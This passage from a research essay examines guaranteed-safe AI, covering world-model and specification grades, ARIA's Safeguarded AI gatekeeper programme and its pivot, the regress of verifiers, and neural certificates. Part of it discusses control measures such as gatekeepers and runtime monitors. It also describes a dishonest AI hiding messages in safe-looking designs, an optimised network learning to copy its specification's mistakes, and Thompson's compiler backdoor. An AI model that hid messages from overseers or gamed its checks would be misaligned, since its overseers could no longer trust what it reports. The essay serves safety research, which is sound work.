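e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

If a rule uses five concepts that each fail on 1% of inputs, it can fail to mean what was intended on up to 5% of inputs. A richer specification may therefore express what people want more fully but be less reliable.

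Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The scale starts with no guarantee, followed by various kinds of testing. Higher grades go to methods that bound the probability of breaking the specification, or that provably approach the right answer as they get more data or computing time. Formal proof is at the top. A network can search for a proof without becoming part of the trusted base, as in the Signal proofs.

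Under the definition, a system at level 0 for specifications or verifiers does not count as guaranteed-safe AI, because it lacks a necessary part. A system that has only passed tests and attacks by human testers doesn't count either. Ammann contrasts guaranteed-safe AI with such testing, since testers can't try every input and so can't give a rigorous bound.

Trained simulators and learned concepts are harder to classify. The definition requires a quantitative guarantee but doesn't require that anyone can read the world model or the specification, so a flawless proof about a black-box simulator would literally satisfy it. In the runway proof, for example, the rule about staying on the runway is written in plain numbers and the verifier covers every case the model allows, but the images come from a level 1 generator. The high grades for the specification and verifier don't make up for the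 low grade for the world model.

### How much learning each agenda trusts

Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro, Sanjit Seshia and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper that defines guaranteed-safe AI. Each had also worked on his own research agenda, and these agendas differ in how much learning they leave in the trusted base.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want almost no learned components in the system that finally runs. A neural network may discover a useful algorithm, but other AI tools would then extract it, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. The hardware would run only code that has such a proof, and further proofs about the hardware itself would rest on a formal description of physics. If all this worked, people would have to trust the description of physics, the specification and a proof checker, none of which would contain a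 trained network.

The Singapore Consensus, which lists this extraction of code from networks as a research direction, gives the example of a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket and can usually program that method, but can't program the method by which they recognise their mother. The Consensus therefore describes the approach as a form of capability reduction, in which the verified system keeps only the knowledge it can write down. Detecting a pedestrian in a photograph is much more like recognising one's mother than like steering a rocket, so for systems that have to see, this agenda needs either a breakthrough in turning perception into code or a learned component.

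Seshia and colleagues accept the perception network but write the specification as rules for the whole vehicle, which keeps the network's concepts out of it. An engineer could then state an explicit assumption about how the network's reports relate to the objects on the road, for instance that the network places every object within half a metre of its true position. The proof then contains no learned component, but it holds only while the assumption does, and testers have to find out how often that is. Because the assumption is explicit, they know exactly what to measure, which they wouldn't if it were implicit in a generator's weights.

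Learning is central to the system Bengio proposes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The proposal starts from the danger of an AI that makes confidently wrong predictions about harm. A neural network would learn to propose many theories that explain the data, rather than settle on one, and to weigh them by how well they account for what people have observed. To judge whether an action is safe, the system would consult these theories together, and a bound on the probability of harm would make it favour the more alarming ones.

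In the grid example, a system that kept only the model it weighted most heavily would report a risk of 1 in 10,000, while one that kept both models would flag that something might be badly wrong. The weights come from a network, though, which may also fail to propose the theory that matters. The individual theories could in principle be short enough to read, but their weighting would remain in the trusted base as a learned component, which puts the agenda near level 2 on the world-model scale.

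### The gatekeeper

The largest attempt to build guaranteed-safe AI began in Britain in 2024, when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme set out to build what ARIA calls a gatekeeper, an AI meant to work out how other agents could cause harm and make that harm less likely. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) names balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as possible uses. In each, people would agree on limits for that application, and the gatekeeper would keep the agent within them. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) describes the intended standard as a probabilistic guarantee that a particular action will cause no harm.

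Ammann explains one design that would let a gatekeeper supervise an agent that nobody understands. The design pairs an advanced controller, which may be any black box, with a simple, cautious baseline controller that engineers have verified. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can still keep the system safe from there. The gatekeeper lets the advanced controller take an action only if the action would leave the system in a recoverable state. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

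The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. If the gatekeeper approves an action, the next state is also recoverable. If it refuses, the baseline controller takes over while recovery is still possible. This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works. The gatekeeper also needs to check only a step or two ahead, which is far easier than proving something about the controller's behaviour over a whole day.

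Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A stationary lorry is 70 metres ahead, and the advanced controller proposes to keep going for another second. That would leave 50 metres, which is enough to stop, so the gatekeeper allows it. A second later the controller proposes the same thing. This would leave only 30 metres, so the gatekeeper brakes instead, and the car stops 10 metres short of the lorry.

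However, the gatekeeper depends on a measurement of the gap. Suppose a camera network reports 80 metres when the true gap is 50. The gatekeeper calculates that 60 metres will remain after another second and approves the action. Only 30 will remain, and even if the car then brakes immediately, it will hit the lorry at 10 metres per second. The design removes the need to trust the network that chooses actions, but the network that locates objects remains in the trusted base. A radar with a known error would avoid this problem for the lorry, but not for a rule that treats children and traffic cones differently.

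Outputs such as engineering designs pose another problem for a gatekeeper, because a dishonest AI might hide a message in a design that meets every safety rule. Ammann suggests proving that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, developers could limit how much information the choice among solutions can carry. Either way, the specification has to narrow the acceptable answers so far that it is harder to write than a rule that only excludes harm.

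Ammann adds a monitor that compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions and switches to a more conservative mode if they diverge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the software tester who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes the monitor but replies that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right to object to the word "guarantee", which many readers will take to be unconditional. The monitor still makes sense, because the proof depends on the world model and the monitor looks for signs that the model has failed. On the runway, for example, it could measure how far each camera image lies from the nearest one that the generator can produce. How useful that would be depends on whether the warning comes early enough and whether the backup can steer without the camera.

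The table compares the agendas with the specification networks of Xie and colleagues.

| Agenda | Learned parts that need no trust | Learned parts in the trusted base | What people still have to validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Networks that discover algorithms or find proofs | None, if everything works | The specification and the model of physics and hardware |
| Seshia and colleagues | The networks under proof | None in the specification; possibly some in the environment model | How objects on the road relate to sensor readings |
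| Xie and colleagues | The driving network | The specification network | How often the detector misses real signs |
| Bengio | The AI agents that the system would judge | The network that proposes and weighs theories | Whether it gives dangerous theories enough weight |
| Safeguarded AI in 2024 | The supervised agents, and the AI that drafts models and finds proofs | None, if experts can audit every model | The models, the specifications and the sensor readings |

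### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Dalrymple published *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, in early 2024. Dalrymple aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers.

ARIA divided the work into three areas. "Scaffolding" would produce a language for writing world models and specifications, and a platform for storing them and checking proof certificates. "Machine learning" would use frontier AI to help experts in each field build the world models, and "applications" would test the whole system. So the plan relied heavily on learning to produce world models and proofs, but acceptance would depend on a checker and human experts.

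In April 2025, ARIA (2025) invited proposals for the machine-learning area of Safeguarded AI, a programme whose scientific director was Bengio. It planned to fund a new organisation, based in Britain, that would turn frontier AI techniques into a general-purpose workflow for Safeguarded AI. ARIA wanted a diverse board whose key mission would include overseeing how the organisation developed and released its models and code. The funders evidently thought the AI used to build a gatekeeper might itself be dangerous in the wrong hands.

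The organisation never got its funding. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview published by ARIA, David Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected across the last four or five releases. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because general-purpose models would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the agency did.

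ARIA moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof, cancelled the machine-learning area of its Safeguarded AI programme, and renamed the other two areas "tooling" and "applications". The £18 million figure comes from Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, dated May 2026. By then Ammann directed the programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as technical advisor.

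Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. The programme has dropped the plan to persuade the world that all powerful AI should pass through a gatekeeper, but it keeps the gatekeeper as an engineering pattern. One possible application is a system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, which engineers would certify as a whole.

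The bet on general-purpose models looks good so far for software, given the AI-written proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries. But people can define a program's possible behaviours exactly, so these proofs are weaker evidence about whether AI can also write sound models of roads, hospitals or power stations, which was the other half of the cancelled area's purpose.

The programme's first target is now cybersecurity. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall that would secure connections between two points on the internet. Water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections. Dalrymple justifies the choice partly on speed, because results come sooner in information technology and AI is making skilled cyberattacks available to more people.

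The choice also avoids the stop-sign problem. A data packet has a written format, so an engineer can state exactly which packets a firewall should let through without training a network to define a packet. Such a demonstration would be useful and would show that AI can produce proofs at scale, but it wouldn't test whether anyone can trust a proof that contains a learned concept.

In the new thesis, neural networks serve mainly as controllers and as certificates. The tools must be able to describe a neural controller, in a power grid for example, so that engineers can verify it. Ammann considers this a practical problem more than a conceptual one, because a neural network is a continuous function and the planned language already covers continuous functions. For a certificate, training produces a function whose validity would imply that the controller is safe, and a separate program checks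 that function. AI does the search, "while the checker stays small and trusted". Neither role puts a network into the trusted base, provided the checker examines the actual network and covers every case in the world model.

As machines do more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the programme funds tools to help people audit both. The thesis leaves open how much AI can help without people trusting it blindly, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned future models turn out to be.

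The specifications that Ammann describes are statements in temporal logic with probabilities. One kind limits the chance of a harmful outcome compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A simple version would be

P(harm | the system acts) − P(harm | it does nothing) ≤ δ.

On a power grid, engineers can define "harm" numerically, for example as the frequency leaving the band between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. But Ammann's list of possible applications also includes robots that work among people. There, "harm" involves what happens to people, whom the robot has to find in its camera images. A language that can describe neural networks would let engineers put one in the formula to find them. The specification would then be back at level 4, with readable logic that depends on a trained network.

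## Does trusting a learned specification start an endless regress?

Suppose a robot's safety rule uses a trained network to decide where people are. Somebody has to check that network, but a specification to check it against would need a trained network too. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A guarantee deserves trust only if its specification does.
2. A specification with a learned component deserves trust only if somebody has checked that component.
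3. Checking a component means comparing it with a specification of what it should do.
4. For concepts such as "person" or "stop sign", that further specification must itself contain a learned component.
5. By steps 2 to 4, every further specification needs another one, without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks, so no guarantee with a learned specification deserves trust.

The argument works only if "check" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. If it means "prove correct for every input", step 3 is true, because a proof needs a formal statement to prove, but step 2 sets too high a standard. Nobody has proved that driving examiners recognise stop signs, and people reasonably trust them anyway. If "check" means "gather good evidence", step 2 is plausible but step 3 is false. Someone can mark a detector's mistakes on 10,000 photographs without using a written definition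 of a stop sign.

Proof alone can't establish that a learned specification is right, so at some point people have to accept something on grounds other than proof.

The ancient Greek sceptics argued that anyone who has to justify every reason they give must either give reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at a claim they haven't justified. Engineers face the same choice. They can't build an infinite chain of specifications, and testing a detector on photographs it labelled itself would be circular, so they have to stop at something unproved, which is the trusted base. But the sceptics' argument applies to every belief, including the belief that a lift door is shut, so it is no special reason to distrust learned specifications. It is more useful to ask which stopping points are reasonable.

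The regress can start at the checker, at the translation of people's wishes into a formal specification, or at the meaning of a learned concept. Computer scientists were debating the first two long before specifications included neural networks.

### Who verifies the verifier?

In the 1970s, many computer scientists hoped that programmers would prove important software correct. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that this was bound to fail. That November, the same journal printed letters about their article under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979).

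In one of them, Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia set out the regress of checkers. He considered Euclid, a programming language whose designers expected people to verify every program written in it. Suppose someone writes an automatic verifier in Euclid. The verifier is important enough that it should be verified too, and the obvious tool is the verifier itself. A report that it is correct would not prove it correct, because a faulty verifier might report the same thing. If the rules forbid a verifier to verify itself, a higher-level verifier has to check it, and that one then needs verifying too.

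De Millo and colleagues conceded that Abramson was technically right but denied that this made verification meaningless. They argued instead that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. They thought nobody would ever do this for the 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program.

They illustrate the process with a dispute between two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who had announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group produced a proof supporting the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. A separate attempt at the same problem had changed the balance of evidence without anyone verifying a verifier.

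De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program. The proofs about seL4 and Signal's code have refuted that. People don't have to read a long proof if a small program can check it for them. In *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), Lipton asked whether he and his co-authors had missed the point, though he still values proofs that give new insight over ones that merely check. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had replied to them in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later commented that they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions, partly because they took as their opponents the most naive advocates of verification, of whom he admitted there had been quite a few.

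A checker also depends on the software beneath it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), one of the creators of Unix, describes an attack through a compiler, the program that turns source code into an executable file. He first altered a compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then compile once and delete all traces from the source. The compiler would keep adding the password to the login program and both changes to new copies of itself, even when the source code for both programs was clean. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who use untrusted programs, and that the same attack would work lower down, in the processor's microcode.

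This looks like a regress with no way out, since any tool that inspects the compiler might itself come from a corrupted compiler. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, found a practical answer. In the simplest case, a suspect compiler A is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with itself. The test uses a second compiler, T:

1. Compile A's source code with T. Call the result X.
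2. Compile A's source code again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will usually contain different machine instructions because different compilers made them. But if neither contains a trick, both follow the same source code, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If Y is identical to A, then A's source code accurately describes what A does. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted.

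T only has to be free of any trick that affects this particular test, not trustworthy in general, and the defender can choose T after the attacker has acted. A successful test shows that people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source, as programmers routinely do, but it doesn't show that the compiler is harmless.

Evron (2009) told Wheeler in a mailing-list thread that the problem continues up and down the chain of trust forever unless people take something on blind faith. Wheeler accepts that people must trust others, but he sees a large difference between trusting something blindly and trusting it after an independent check. With the check, an attacker has to corrupt two compilers in compatible ways instead of just one.

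The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has since extended the question to verifiers of every kind, including people, communities and AI systems, and concludes that no chain of them can give complete certainty. A language model that checks another AI system needs no trust if it outputs a proof, as with the Signal proofs. If it outputs only the verdict "safe", anyone who relies on that verdict is trusting the model. A second model that reviews the verdict produces another verdict, so Abramson's question applies to it too. The second model may still be worth having if it tends to catch the first model's mistakes.

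### From what people want to a formal text

De Millo and colleagues raise a separate logical objection. People's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so there has to be a step from one to the other, and no formal method can check that step. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, added in his letter that a specification written for a machine is itself a kind of program, and would be about as long as the program under test and just as likely to contain mistakes. A verifier could therefore show only that two encodings of the requirement match each other, not that either matches what people wanted.

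Turner's claim about length is often wrong. A sorting program must output the same items as its input, in sorted order. That requirement fits in one sentence however long and complicated the program is. The lift-door rule is even shorter. In such cases a person can judge the specification far more easily than the program, and the proof that the program meets the specification lets them apply that judgement to the program.

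But Turner's description fits a specification network almost exactly. A proof that the driving network f agrees with the stop-sign detector g compares two trained encodings of "stop sign".

W. D. Maurer, a defender of verification, replied that the field had already given up the view under attack. He separated verification from validation and accepted that nobody can prove what users want. He expected verified programs to go wrong by following their specifications to the letter, like workers in a work-to-rule strike. A program might, for example, send a customer a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had forbidden it.

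Turning wishes into a written specification usually takes several steps. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a public that wants peace. The president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar, and a computer company gets a list of six radar patterns to recognise. Finally, a technician writes a program that distinguishes two volts from four. Each person's text is the specification for the next, so a proof about the technician's program covers only the last step.

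Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, began his address to doctors campaigning against nuclear war by describing a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar signals reflected off the rising moon. The designers' model of the sky did not include that possibility, so a proof based on the model would not have prevented the alarm. The officers on duty doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

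Smith's general point is that a computer acts on the real world but works with a model, which always leaves things out. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to its model, but he maintained that nobody had a theory of how a model relates to the world. People can still use feedback to test a model without writing another specification. When a robot arm reaches for a wheel, for example, the result shows whether its model put the wheel in the right place. This works only where people can tolerate the mistakes they learn from, and a system that launches missiles automatically may not allow a second attempt.

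In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer drew the more drastic conclusion that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform is impossible even in theory. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine has physical effects, which can never be known with certainty. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, counters by using "program" for the mathematical object, which people can prove correct, and "code" for what runs on the device.

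The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gives what is probably the best reply, which is that all applied mathematics is conditional in the way Fetzer describes. A theorem about a bridge holds for the real bridge only if the model fits it, which nobody can prove mathematically. But engineers can have good reasons to believe that the model fits, and therefore to believe the conclusion. Barwise adds that models of computers are better than most, because people built the machines and understand how they work.

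Barwise's last point helps learned specifications much less. People built the detector g, but they did not design how it tells a stop sign from a red advertisement, so their evidence about g has to come mostly from watching what it does.

Mistakes in specifications may also be the ones that cause serious harm. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

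### When the meaning is inside the machine

Thompson's lecture also gives a small example of a definition that disappears from the source code. He wanted his compiler to accept a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. The old compiler didn't recognize \v, so he first wrote the number 11 into the source code and compiled it. The new compiler could translate \v, which let him replace the 11 in the source with \v. The source code then defined \v as \v, and a reader could not tell from it what \v meant, because only the executable file contained the 11. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

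A specification network works in a similar way. The formula contains the words "stop sign", and their meaning is in the weights of g. Anyone who doubts the compiler can extract the 11 and check it against a table of characters, but no table lists the correct weights for g.

For the same reason, Wheeler's method has no full equivalent for networks. If developers had kept the training of g exactly reproducible, they could repeat it and compare the weights, and a match would show that nobody had tampered with them afterwards. But Wheeler's method is useful because people can then read the source code and see what the compiler does. A network's equivalent of source code is its training program and thousands of pictures, and nobody can learn from reading them what the network will do with a sign half covered in snow.

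### "Moved it around a bit"

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds applies the old argument to guaranteed-safe AI, telling its supporters that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He distinguishes four layers: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. Things can go wrong between any two of them, so he advises, in effect, using few layers. Hypothesis, the testing library he maintained, leaves out the specification and tries random inputs to see whether the implementation violates a property.

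Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model at least makes assumptions explicit. They also make the stronger claim that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

In her response to critics, Ammann makes the weaker claim that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't clearly need more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones. She also points out that different people can inspect and criticise a written specification. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the training of a language model, because it isn't entirely clear what those principles amount to in the model's behaviour.

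In his reply to the talk, Steve Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness. That would make a proof necessary, which is compatible with Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a proof isn't sufficient.

The defenders are right that the regress isn't an objection to their approach in particular. But that doesn't show that a chain through a world model is better than a shorter one. Engineers who test a driving network on real roads have to assume that those roads resemble the ones it will drive on later. The runway proof adds assumptions about its image generator and steering rate, which allow it to cover far more situations than any test could.

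The stronger claim by Dalrymple and colleagues also goes too far unless "ensure" means "prove". Doctors had good evidence about the effects of aspirin decades before anyone could explain how it works. A trial on real patients doesn't need an accurate model of the body, because it tests the drug on the body directly. But the results may not hold for patients or doses very different from those in the trial.

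Moving part of a problem outside a proof can make the proof much simpler, as one exchange shows. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed machines that could provably make only safe DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that a given sequence is harmless to humans, which he thought would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else.

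The proof then doesn't establish whether the listed sequences are harmless. The board has to judge that, and it may get it wrong. But the problem is now easier for people to deal with. The board can examine the sequences one at a time, before anyone makes them, and leave out any it doubts. A clever AI system also can't add to the list by finding a gap in the machine's software, if the proof's other assumptions hold.

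### When another link helps

Adding another link helps if the new object of trust is smaller than the old one, is easier to judge, or fails independently of it. The first two conditions apply when people trust the new object instead of the old one, and the third applies when they keep both.

Take replacement first. Suppose direct evidence about a component leaves a probability a that it is wrong. Engineers then compare the component with a further specification. Let b be the probability that this specification is wrong and c the probability that the comparison contains a mistake. If they rely only on the new link,

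P(the component is wrong) ≤ b + c.

The link lowers the bound only if b + c < a. If a is 5%, b is 1% and c is 0.5%, the bound falls from 5% to 1.5%. A short written rule might achieve that. But if the further specification is another trained network, no better understood than the component, b is also about 5% and the bound rises to 5.5%.

In a chain of n comparisons, the bound is

P(the component is wrong) ≤ bₙ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

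where bₙ is the probability that the last specification is wrong. Ten comparisons with a 0.5% chance of a mistake in each add five percentage points, whatever stands at the end. So a longer chain is worth building only if it leads to something much easier to trust. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's preference for short chains, but it also shows when a long one is justified.

Independence works differently. Suppose that one check lets 5% of faulty components through and a second check does the same. The share of faulty components that pass both is

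P(first passes it) × P(second passes it, given that the first did).

If the checks fail independently, the chance that a faulty component passes both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second check passes 80% of the faulty components that got past the first, the chance is 4%, barely better than the 5% for one check. A second AI reviewer that is no more reliable than the first can therefore still be valuable as an additional check if the two rarely make the same mistakes. The topologists' third proof and Wheeler's second compiler are persuasive for the same reason.

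De Millo and colleagues held that a proof has value only if people derived the program and the specification independently, and they saw how easily that independence is lost in practice. When a program fails during development, programmers change it in light of the specification, or change the specification in light of the failure. Either way, the two begin to share mistakes. This argument overstates the problem for a short rule that people can judge on its own merits. The proof that a lift obeys the door rule has value even if the programmer had the rule in mind throughout. But the problem is serious for specifications that nobody can judge by reading.

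They also warned of what they called the Titanic effect. The more firmly designers believe that a system can't fail, the more of its other protections they remove, and the worse the eventual failure. Euclid's designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because they reasoned that errors should not occur in verified programs. A proof used this way replaces the safeguards that would have caught its false assumptions. Ammann and Dalrymple's group recommend monitors, which avoid this mistake because they stay in place after the proof succeeds.

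### Stacking detectors and pairing them

The stop-sign rule shows what the regress amounts to for a specification network. Suppose somebody distrusts the detector g and checks it against another detector, h, by proving that whenever h outputs "yes", so does g. Every sign that g misses is then a sign that h misses. Together with the original proof about the driving network f, this gives

{signs where f fails} ⊆ {signs that g misses} ⊆ {signs that h misses}.

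A third detector above h would add another set on the right, at least as large as the others, so the bound on f's failures can never improve as the stack grows. If h misses 200 of 10,000 signs, the proofs show that f fails on at most 200. Testing g on the same photographs might have shown that g misses only 150, which would give a tighter bound with one fewer network. Checking g against h makes sense only where people know more about h than about g, for instance because they have tested h in fog but not g.

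Engineers can instead put the two detectors side by side and require f to brake if either of them outputs "yes". If f satisfies that rule, it can fail only at signs that both detectors miss:

{signs where f fails} ⊆ {signs that g misses} ∩ {signs that h misses}.

Suppose detectors g and h each miss 200 of the 10,000 signs. If their misses are unrelated, both miss about four of the same signs. If h misses 160 of the 200 that g misses, the bound is 160. Using both detectors also produces more false alarms, about twice as many as using one if both raise them equally often and rarely on the same input.

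A single specification network only partly passes the test for a useful link. The detector g may be smaller than the driving network f, but this hardly matters, because nobody can read 10,000 weights any better than a million. The detector is easier to judge because it has a single task. Separate training data helps it fail independently of f, but developers can undo this independence by adjusting f until it passes, because f may then learn to copy g's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general danger as Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it applies to is good at optimising.

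The reply that guaranteed-safe AI makes its assumptions explicit is also weaker here. If the assumption is that a perception system places every object within half a metre of its true position, a reviewer can think of a doubtful case, such as a glass door, and measure the error. The weights of g are explicit in that they specify exactly which function the proof refers to, but reading them doesn't suggest a single case to test. Ammann's complaint about Constitutional AI applies almost word for word, because the rule contains the readable word "pedestrian" but it isn't clear what that word amounts to in the network's behaviour.

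Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a world model should ideally be interpretable so that people can trust it, and that learned models of human preferences typically are not interpretable, which they call a serious issue. So their defence against the charge that they only move the problem is strongest for the world models and specifications near the top of their scales.

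Engineers can recover some of the benefit by writing down a claim about the network, for example that g misses at most 2% of stop signs in daylight on British roads. A reviewer can understand that claim, ask about dusk, and demand the test results. Because g's weights are a fixed object, a solver can also search for images on which g and a second detector disagree, and a person can then judge which detector is wrong. Nobody can run that search on a driving network that has no separate specification, because its stop-sign detection isn't available as a separate object.

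## Which learned parts need no trust at all?

Some learned components never enter the trusted base, however badly their training went. Suppose someone asks a neural network for two factors of 8,051, and it outputs 83 and 97. Finding factors takes a search, but anyone can check these with one multiplication. The check doesn't depend on how the network found the numbers or how well it answers other questions.

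Formal proofs have the same asymmetry. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, so a simple program can check a proof that took years to find. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing Norman Megill, the creator of the proof system Metamath, say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. People have to understand that code, but not the proof or the AI that found it.

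In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee used this asymmetry to let a computer run code from untrusted suppliers. Under their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the host computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only their own memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the host runs the program only if the proof passes a check. If someone tampers with the program, either the check fails and the host refuses to run it, or the check passes and the altered program still obeys the policy.

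Proof assistants such as Lean follow the same principle, with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step. But the whole trusted base can be large even when the checker is small. The AI-written proofs about Signal's code, for example, still depend on long specifications and a description of the processor.

### Certificates that a network can learn

Engineers often try to prove that a physical system settles down by looking for a quantity that behaves like energy. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. A Lyapunov function V generalises this energy to other systems. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. If such a function exists, the system is stable.

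Take a system whose state is a single number x, and let x′ be the state one step later. An engineer's model says that x′ = 0.5x, and a trained network proposes V(x) = x². Then

V(x′) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x² < x² for every x ≠ 0.

A solver looks for a counterexample, a nonzero x with 0.25x² ≥ x², and proves that there is none, so the certificate passes. Starting from 8, the model predicts 4, 2 and 1, while V falls from 64 to 16, 4 and 1.

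Now suppose the engineer's model is wrong and the real system follows x′ = 1.1x. From 8 it moves to 8.8, 9.68 and about 10.6, and keeps growing. V rises by 21% at every step. The proof is still valid for x′ = 0.5x, so rechecking it will find no mistake. Checking the certificate removes the need to trust the network that found V, but people still have to trust the world model.

An engineer who is unsure of the factor can model it as a range. If x′ = ax, then V(x′) = a²x², which is smaller than x² whenever a lies strictly between −1 and 1. A solver could check the certificate for every a from 0.3 to 0.9, and V would fall by at least 19% at each step. This over-approximation tolerates a fairly poor measurement, but someone still has to establish that the real factor lies in the range, which does not include 1.1.

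Anyone can guess x² for such a simple system, but no general method constructs Lyapunov functions for nonlinear ones. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, train a network to find them:

1. A learner trains V to meet the conditions at a set of sample points.
2. A solver searches the whole region for a point where V isn't positive or isn't falling.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it and some nearby points to the samples and trains again.
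4. If the solver proves that no such point exists, V is a valid certificate.

Abate and colleagues give the example of a system with two variables that change according to ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y, where the dots denote rates of change. They wanted a certificate for a disc of radius 100. A network with two hidden neurons passed on the third attempt, after the solver had found a counterexample to each of the first two. The loop is not guaranteed to end. In their timing tests, every network with two hidden layers ran out of time once the radius reached 200.

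Even if V falls everywhere inside the region, a trajectory that starts near the edge might leave it. The guarantee therefore covers only starting points from which V would have to rise before the trajectory could leave.

The neural network V forms part of the proof, yet nobody has to trust it. People wrote the conditions that V must meet, the solver checks them at every point, and V doesn't have to represent anything in the world. The stop-sign detector g can't be checked this way, because nobody can write down the condition that a correct detector must meet.

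### Chips and random systems

A chip designer often has to show that something keeps happening. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) describe a buffer that repeatedly fills with data packets and empties, and that should become full infinitely often. To prove this, they train a network to output a number that falls at every clock cycle of any run in which the buffer never becomes full again. In this example the number counts down from 14 just after the buffer was full, through 8 when it is empty, to 1 when it is full again. The number has a lowest possible value, so it can't fall forever, and a run in which the buffer never becomes full again is impossible.

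Giacobbe and colleagues train the network on random simulations of the chip, then convert its weights to integers and use a solver to check whether any step the design allows breaks the rule. They tried 194 tasks based on ten standard designs, with a limit of five hours per task. Their method completed 180, the better of two commercial tools completed 156, and two leading academic tools completed 117 and 57. Their method failed on all ten tasks from one design because training got stuck, but in those cases it gave no answer rather than a false proof. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme helped to fund the work.

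On 97% of the tasks, training the network took less time than checking it. Training only has to fit sampled steps, while the solver has to rule out an exception among all possible steps. Checking is still easier than proving the property without a certificate, as the rival tools tried to do.

For systems with random behaviour, the certificate is a function whose expected value never rises, which mathematicians call a supermartingale. Suppose V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

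E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x),

where the left side is the average of V at the next step. Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state x₀ is at most V(x₀). If the chance were higher, the average of V would have to rise at some point.

Let a reading x double with probability 1/3 and halve with probability 2/3 at each step, and let any value of 100 or more be unsafe. With V(x) = x/100, the average next value is

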